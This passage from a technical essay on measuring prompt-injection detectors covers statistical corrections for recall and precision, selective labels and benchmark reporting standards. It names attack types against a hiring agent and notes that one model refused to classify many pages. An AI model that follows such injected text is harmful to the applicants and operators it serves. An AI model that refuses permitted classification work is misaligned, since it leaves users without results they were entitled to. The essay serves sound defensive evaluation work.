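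The third correction adjusts for the mix of attacks. The panel sorts the injections into direct instructions, such as an order to rank the applicant first, and forged context, such as a fake note that the applicant has already passed screening. The company has also planted 200 attacks of each type, plus 200 that try to steal other applicants' data:

| | Caught in traffic | Missed in traffic | Recall in traffic | Recall on planted attacks |
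|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 700 | 200 | 78% | 95% |
| Forged context | 80 | 320 | 20% | 55% |
| Data theft | None found | None found | Unknown | 92% |

The planted attacks alone would give a recall of 81%. The first two types would be in the right order, but the planted attacks are easier to catch than the real ones, so the 92% for data theft is probably too high as well.

To learn about the new client, the panel reads 2,000 randomly chosen past applications from the hospitals and finds five injections of each of the first two types. Ten injections are too few to measure the detector's recall, but they are enough for a rough estimate of the attack mix and prevalence. With half of the attacks in each type, standardised recall is 0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × 20%, or 49%.

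The last correction uses the hospitals' prevalence of 0.5% in place of the 1.3% in the original traffic. The detector's false-positive rate was 220 in 98,700, or 0.22%, so Bayes' rule gives a precision of 52%. The following table shows all the steps, with approximate 95% intervals that cover sampling error:

| Correction | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% (90–95%) | 80% (76–83%) |
| Sampling weights | 57% (48–66%) | 80% (76–83%) |
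| Judges' errors | 60% (47–72%) | 78% (74–81%) |
| Hospitals' attack mix | 49% (29–69%) | 74% (65–82%) |
| Hospitals' prevalence | 49% (29–69%) | 52% (34–70%) |

The weights change recall most, by 36 points, but they require few assumptions because the company chose the sampling rates itself. The attack mix adds the most uncertainty because it is based on ten injections. Treating the 50:50 mix as exact would give a recall interval of 40–57%, which is too narrow.

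The riskiest assumption, which the intervals don't account for, is that the detector's false-positive rate will be the same for the hospitals. PIGuard's rate was a hundred times higher on AgentDojo's tool outputs than on BIPIA's text. If this detector's rate rose only to 2%, perhaps because the hospitals use a different form, precision would fall from 52% to 11%. The company can test this assumption without any more labelling by running the detector on the 2,000 applications the panel has already read. It should flag about nine if the rate stays the same, and about 45 if the rate is 2%.

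Recall within each type might also change, and ten injections can't show whether it does. Once the agent is in use at the hospitals, reading a sample of flagged applications will measure precision directly, but measuring recall will also require reading a sample of unflagged ones.

### Cost, privacy and changing attacks

Most of the work goes into finding missed attacks. In the example, 91% of the applications the judges read were unflagged. At two minutes each, the judges' first reading would take about 180 hours. If prevalence were 1 in 1,000 and recall still 60%, the judges would have to read about 65,000 unflagged items to find 26 missed injections, which would take more than 2,000 hours.

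*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) presents a method for choosing which items to label when as few as one in a million is positive. The method starts with a model's estimate of how likely each item is to be positive, then updates each item's chance of selection as labels come in. With a fixed number of labels, it had a lower average error than earlier methods. Like sampling by detector score, it would help less with attacks designed to look ordinary.

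A language model could do the first reading and leave the panel to check it. This would greatly reduce the panel's reading, but the panel must still read a random sample of what the model labels benign, and the size of that sample limits the precision of the whole estimate.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because the messages an agent reads are often confidential. A company can have its own staff label them and publish only the counts, but outsiders then can't check the labels. Chen and colleagues rewrote the pages instead, but dropped 17% of those the panel had accepted because they still failed a privacy or quality check after three attempts. If emails failed more often than news articles, the published set would contain too few attacks sent by email. Running the detectors on the original pages as well, and publishing both sets of scores, would show whether rewriting or dropping pages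 had changed the results.

Attacks also change while the evaluators are collecting them. Spreading the example's labels over six months would leave only about three confirmed misses per month, too few to show a trend. A fixed set of planted attacks helps explain a drop in recall on real attacks. If recall on the planted set stays the same, the attacks have probably changed. If it falls too, the company should first look for a change in the detector or in the software that formats its input.

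### When a deployed detector has already blocked content

Many companies that want to evaluate a detector already have one in use. If that detector deletes what it blocks, the only injections left in the traffic are the ones it missed. Bossuyt and colleagues similarly warn that a clinical test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the tests patients have already had.

This can make a better detector look worse. Suppose the old detector blocks 780 of 1,300 injections, a recall of 60%. A new one would catch 90% of those 780 and 40% of the 520 that the old one misses, for a recall of 70%. But its measured recall on the remaining traffic is only 40%, so the company might keep the old detector.

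Machine learning researchers study this as the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. For example, a judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal version to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues and describes verification bias as the closely related problem in medicine.

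Injection detection has an advantage here because text a detector has blocked still exists unless someone deletes it. A company can keep a copy of everything the detector receives, store the blocked items where no agent can read them, and sample from the complete record. If the company counts only attacks that work as injections, it can replay the sampled items in a sandbox to see whether they work.

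Even if every input is recorded, the detector can change which inputs occur. When it drops a tool output, the agent may take a different path, and the outputs it would otherwise have read are never produced. Attackers may also respond to the detector. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models both problems, with a deployed model that determines which labels its operator sees and changes the cases that arrive later. Running a new detector on stored traffic therefore estimates only how it would have handled past attacks.

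BrowseSafe++ has the opposite kind of selection. Chen and colleagues kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages that the deployed classifier flagged and up to 3,000 a day that matched a text pattern, but no others. A random sample of 1,000 pages a day that were neither flagged nor matched would have added about a third to the panel's work. It might have found only a few injections (about four at a rate of one in 100,000), but it would have put an upper limit on how many both the classifier and the text pattern had missed.

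### What an injection benchmark should report

Clinical researchers have tools for judging accuracy studies and for reporting them. As Pavlou and colleagues describe it, readers use QUADAS-2 to judge studies for bias in four areas: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. A revision, *QUADAS-3*, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers using it first describe an ideal accuracy trial and then judge each accuracy estimate separately. Separate judgments suit injection benchmarks well, because the same benchmark can give a sound estimate of recall and a useless estimate of precision.

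STARD 2015, by Bossuyt and colleagues, lists 30 items that authors should report when they study a medical test of any kind. STARD-AI followed in *Nature Medicine* in September 2025, and the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it as a guideline for the whole study report. The STARD-AI protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that the guideline was needed because researchers had published much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms without AI-specific guidance, which made the studies hard to appraise and compare.

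Injection detectors are AI systems too, so a benchmark report needs details such as the detector's prompt and training data as well as the usual clinical items. A short version could have eight items:

| What to report | Related part of STARD 2015 or QUADAS-2 |
|---|---|
| The definition of an injection, the intended use and the unit scored | Intended use; reference standard |
| Where, when and how items were selected, including any earlier filtering | Patient selection |
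| Numbers of each attack type and of harmless text that resembles an attack | Severity of disease; alternative diagnoses |
| Each detector's version, prompt, known training data and threshold, and when the threshold was set | Index test |
| Who labelled the items, what they could see and how often they disagreed | Reference standard; blinding |
| The number of items at each stage, including those nobody checked | Flow diagram; missing data |
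| A two-by-two table for each detector, with refusals shown separately | Cross-tabulation; indeterminate results |
| Recall by attack type, false-positive rate by kind of text, and precision at several prevalences, all with intervals | Accuracy estimates and their precision |

The way an evaluation counts refusals can change its score a great deal. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25–30% of the BrowseSafe++ pages. Chen and colleagues report that its false-positive rate on HTML pages is 6.5% when they exclude refusals and 23.6% when they count each one as a flag. Pavlou and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for unclear medical test results, which counts them as errors whether or not the patient has the disease.

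### The list applied to WAInjectBench

Liu and colleagues do well on several of these items. They give the number of attacks from each source, name the model behind each text detector, publish the prompts, and report recall and false-positive rates by category. They also say that none of the text detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents before the main comparison.

These details are enough to rebuild PromptArmor's two-by-two table:

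| | Malicious segments | Benign segments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 274 | 3 |
| Not flagged | 717 | 2,704 |

PromptArmor's overall recall is 28%, but it caught 46% of the attacks with an explicit instruction and none of the others. PromptArmor uses a prompt to check whether the text contains "a prompt injection or malicious instruction", which may not cover a false price in a caption. The benchmark's definition of an attack is broader than the prompt's, so the 28% partly measures that mismatch.

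Precision is 99% in this table because 27% of the segments are malicious. If only 1 in 1,000 were malicious, precision would be about 20%, with a range of roughly 8% to 55% because the estimate relies on only three false alarms. Liu and colleagues don't report precision or how it depends on prevalence. They give a confidence interval for only one recall figure, the one for the 84 malicious comments and issue reports, and none for the false-positive rates.

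Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. PromptArmor's recall on the comments and issue reports is 61% in the main results but 70% in the test with rewritten attacks, with no explanation. A table of recall at fixed false-positive rates has columns headed 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01%, yet recall rises from left to right, which is impossible if the limit is getting stricter. The text gives the limits as 0.5%, 1% and 5%, which fits the rise in recall.

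The most important gap is in the benign labels. Liu and colleagues describe where the 2,707 benign segments came from and say that they selected the comments and issue reports by hand, but they don't describe anyone checking the segments for injections. A check could start with the 46 segments that at least one text detector flagged. Reading them would take only an hour or two and show how many of the counted false alarms really are false. Reading a random 300 of the other 2,661 would take longer, but if none contained an injection, it would put an upper bound of about 1% on contamination among them.
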